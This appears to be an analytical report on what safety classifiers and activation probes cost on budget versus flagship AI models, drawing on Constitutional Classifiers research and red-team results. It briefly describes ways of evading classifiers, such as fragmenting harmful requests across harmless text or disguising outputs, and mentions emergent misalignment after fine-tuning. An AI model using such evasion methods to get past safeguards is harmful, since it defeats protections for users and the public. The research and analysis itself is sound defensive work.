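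The attack success rates from Howe and colleagues don't apply to commercial products. GCG requires access to a model's parameters, which customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't have, and the researchers mostly tested classifiers rather than chatbots. The trade-off between examples and computation is more likely to apply, because the computation needed to train any model of this kind depends on its size.

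The capability-gap curve has the best support for commercial models. The version fitted to the Qwen2.5 family predicted attack success against closed reasoning models from OpenAI and Google fairly well. The curve is also consistent with the order of the GPT-6 tiers on biology jailbreaks. But it works best when models have had similar safety training, and companies can choose to spend more on one tier than another. That may be one reason capability predicted robustness so poorly in the UK AI Security Institute's comparison across companies.

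Emergent misalignment matters most when someone fine-tunes a model, which a provider may do itself or let customers do. If the trend from open models holds, the flagship needs closer checks after narrow training than the budget model does. The budget model still needs checks, because even harmless training data can weaken its refusals.

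## What safety classifiers cost on a low-priced model

A provider can make a small model safer with more training and testing, but it earns very little from each request to that model. Filtering a request can cost the same whether a budget model or a flagship answers it, so the filter takes up a much larger share of the budget model's price. With the first safety classifiers that Anthropic described in January 2025, this gave providers a strong financial reason to protect cheap tiers less. The design Anthropic published a year later makes that reason much weaker.

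### One-off, per-model and per-request costs

A provider pays for some safety work once and uses it across a family of models. This work includes writing the usage policy, collecting examples of harmful and harmless conversations, and building software that generates attacks. Adding a budget model to the family barely raises these costs.

The provider has to repeat evaluations and human attack testing for each model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic paid outside testers a total of $95,000 to attack one system. A request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs $0.0015 on Claude Haiku 5.5 and $0.06 on Claude Opus 5.5. To earn $95,000 in revenue, Anthropic would have to sell about 63 million such requests on Haiku or 1.6 million on Opus.

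Even so, the $95,000 paid to testers is small for Anthropic, which had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If Haiku models brought in 1% of that, the payments would equal about 0.06% of Haiku's revenue for the period. Anthropic has $131 billion in funds, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so skilled testers and time before a launch are probably scarcer than money.

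Classifiers, monitoring and reviewing flagged accounts are the costs that grow with use. A low price matters most for these costs, because selling more requests doesn't lower the cost per request.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models trained to classify text. In the 2025 system, one classifier checked the user's input, and another scored the main model's answer after every token and could stop it partway. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Anthropic used a language model to turn this list into example conversations, varied them by translating, rewording and adding known jailbreak techniques, and trained the classifiers on the results.

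About 183 active testers attacked the prototype for an estimated 4,720 hours, and none reported an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it too strict to sell.

Anthropic then trained improved classifiers from the small Claude 3.5 Haiku and used them to protect the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet from requests about chemical weapons. In automated tests, the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% to less than 5%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

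That last figure would have been much higher on a cheap model. Sharma and colleagues calculated it from Anthropic's list prices, using an average request of 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. Willison, in *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, lists Haiku 3.5 at $0.80 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens, and Sonnet 4 at $3 and $15. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost the same as Sonnet 4, the calculation is:

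- average request on Sonnet: 6.71 cents
- average request on Haiku: 1.79 cents
- both classifiers: 1.59 cents, or 24% of the Sonnet price and 89% of the Haiku price

The input classifier accounts for about 97% of the classifiers' cost because users' inputs are much longer than the answers. Dropping it would save the most money but remove a very effective defense. On a sample of the testers' prompts, adding the prototype's input classifier cut the attack success rate from about 14% to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

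A provider could instead save money by protecting a smaller model with a smaller classifier, but this would also weaken the protection. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms.

### A cheaper first check

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could split a harmful request into pieces and scatter them through harmless text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that saw only the answer. The researchers fixed both weaknesses with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the question and answer together. It was more robust but cost 50% more than their version of the older system.

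The first step in cutting the cost was to put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. The smaller classifier read all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the larger one. Many false alarms were acceptable at this stage because flagged conversations were checked again, not refused. The smaller classifier still accounted for 77% of the remaining cost, so the next step was to replace it with something cheaper.

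The replacement was a linear probe, a simple kind of activation classifier. A language model calculates thousands of internal values for every token. The probe multiplies each value by a learned weight and adds the results to get a harmfulness score. Because the model has already calculated these values, the probe adds very little computation. For Google's open model Gemma 3, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

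In the final system, the probe screens every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then uses a weighted combination of their scores to determine whether to block the answer. The table gives each system's cost relative to the older design. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

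| System | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, two classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic claims a 40-fold saving for the final system relative to the exchange classifier. Relative to the older design, the saving is about 29-fold. If the older design cost roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues reported, the final system would add a little under 1% to the cost of a Sonnet model.

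The fall in refusals is harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. Measured against that version, refusals fell by about a third. The final system also had a slightly higher refusal rate than the two designs immediately before it.

The evidence that the newer system is more robust is also limited. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, they would have been expected to find three or four, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The newer system is clearly much cheaper and probably at least as robust.

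Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also discusses this arrangement. It cites earlier work in which a probe followed by a language model performed almost as well as the language model alone and cost little more than the probe alone.

### The price of one request under each design

The effect on a budget model is easiest to see with the request of 10,000 input and 1,000 output tokens. Suppose a separate classifier reads all 11,000 tokens at $0.05 per million, half of Haiku 5.5's input price, and a probe adds 0.1% to the cost of whichever model it runs on. The 0.1% is a generous allowance, since the Gemma estimate is less than 0.001%.

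| | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the request | $0.0015 | $0.06 |
| Separate classifier on every request | $0.00055 (37%) | $0.00055 (0.9%) |
| Probe on every request | $0.0000015 (0.1%) | $0.00006 (0.1%) |
| Probe, with separate classifier on 5.5% | $0.000032 (2.1%) | $0.00009 (0.15%) |

The separate classifier costs the same for both models, so its share of the price is 40 times as large on Haiku. The probe's cost is proportional to the model's, so its share is the same on both. Using both still costs proportionally more on Haiku, but 2% is much easier to absorb than 37%.

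The second stage has to be cheap too, so a provider that cuts the price of its budget model by 90% also needs a cheaper classifier. At Haiku 4.5's list price of $1 per million input tokens, sending 5.5% of these requests to a classifier of that size would add an average of $0.0006 per request. That is 1% of the price of a request to Opus but 40% of the price of a request to Haiku 5.5.

Wrongful refusals can also take up a larger share of revenue on a cheap model. Suppose one wrongful refusal in 100 leads to a support request that costs the provider $5. If 0.38% of requests were wrongly refused, support would cost $190 per million requests, which is about 13% of Haiku's revenue from those requests but only 0.3% of Opus's. At a rate of 0.05%, support would cost $25, less than 2% of Haiku's revenue.

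These percentages are shares of the price, not of Anthropic's profit. If running Haiku 5.5 costs Anthropic 70% of what it charges, the remaining $0.00045 per request wouldn't cover the separate classifier. If it costs 20%, Anthropic could pay for the classifier and keep more than half of the remaining 80%. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but that figure covers the whole company, including the development of new models, so it doesn't show whether the margin on Haiku is thin.

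### What probes change for budget models

A separate classifier reads text, so one classifier can protect several models, but each model needs its own probe. A provider that uses probes therefore avoids most of the cost per request but takes on a cost for each model, which suits a budget model that handles a very large number of requests.

Anthropic already uses probes on its cheapest model, Haiku 5.5. Help Net Security reports that the company ran its adaptive prompt-injection tests on the model both with and without probes. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the cyber safeguards on the more expensive Claude Opus 5 also use a probe, followed by a language-model classifier.

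A probe's accuracy at detecting harm inside a small model is less certain, because Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on Sonnet models. A smaller model may represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests less clearly, in which case its probe would miss more attacks or send more harmless traffic to the second stage.

If OpenAI's activation classifiers resemble Anthropic's probes, running them on GPT-5.6 Luna would cost little per request. That makes thin margins a less likely explanation for why Luna lacks the classifiers that Sol and Terra have.

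### Commercial reasons to protect the cheap tier

Budget models handle so many requests that even rare failures add up, and many of the people affected may be free users. *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* announced Anthropic's model for all users, and OpenAI made Luna the default for free ChatGPT users. Free users don't pay for the filter, but a serious failure in a free product can still damage the reputation of the provider's whole range.

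Business customers may be a stronger influence. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that companies want models that are easy to control and understand. He has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic's finances give the argument some support. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and that many large clients had no long-term contract. Such a customer might use Haiku for routine work and Opus for difficult work. If Haiku leaked the customer's data, Anthropic could lose the Opus revenue too.

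Customers value some protections more than others. Defences against prompt injection protect their own data, while a biological weapons filter mostly protects other people, and customers notice it mainly when it blocks something harmless. Commercial pressure should therefore produce better injection defences than weapons filters on cheap models. Haiku 4.5 fits this pattern because it had an injection classifier but no special biology filters, although Anthropic said it left those filters out because of the model's limited ability.

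Liability could correct part of this imbalance, because damages after a serious incident would depend on the harm, not the price of the request. Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus for investors in its shares that developing more advanced models could increase the risk of harm. About 80 of the document's 261 main pages covered risks of all kinds. But a company may give little weight to an unlikely lawsuit years away, while the cost of a filter appears in its accounts immediately.

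### What providers disclose about spending

No provider appears to have published its safety spending, safety staff or testing hours by model tier. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no total for safety research but acknowledged that this research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

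Anthropic has published one related measure. In a sample week in July 2026, safety work used 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, and 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. These figures cover the whole company and leave out staff costs. They also don't separate research that could help every model from testing of a particular one.

OpenAI used 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, but it doesn't say how it divided that time among Sol, Terra and Luna. Some of the work could have helped all three, since an attack found on one model can be used to test the others.

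Without spending figures, outsiders have to estimate spending from differences in tests, results and safeguards. A shorter list of tests for Luna than for Sol shows that OpenAI published less testing specific to Luna, but not how much Luna gained from work on the whole family. Safety scores are an even weaker guide to spending, because a small model could score lower than the flagship even if the provider spent more on training it to refuse.

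Safeguards in use are somewhat better evidence, because each one costs money to build or run. But a provider may leave one out because the model is less capable, as Anthropic argues for Haiku 5.5's lighter cyber protections. The most informative comparisons are therefore between models with similar dangerous abilities but different protection. Luna and Sol are one such pair in biology, because Luna's laboratory knowledge was close to Sol's. Even so, Luna's missing classifiers could be due to a shortage of engineers or time before launch as easily as to a decision to save money on a cheap product.
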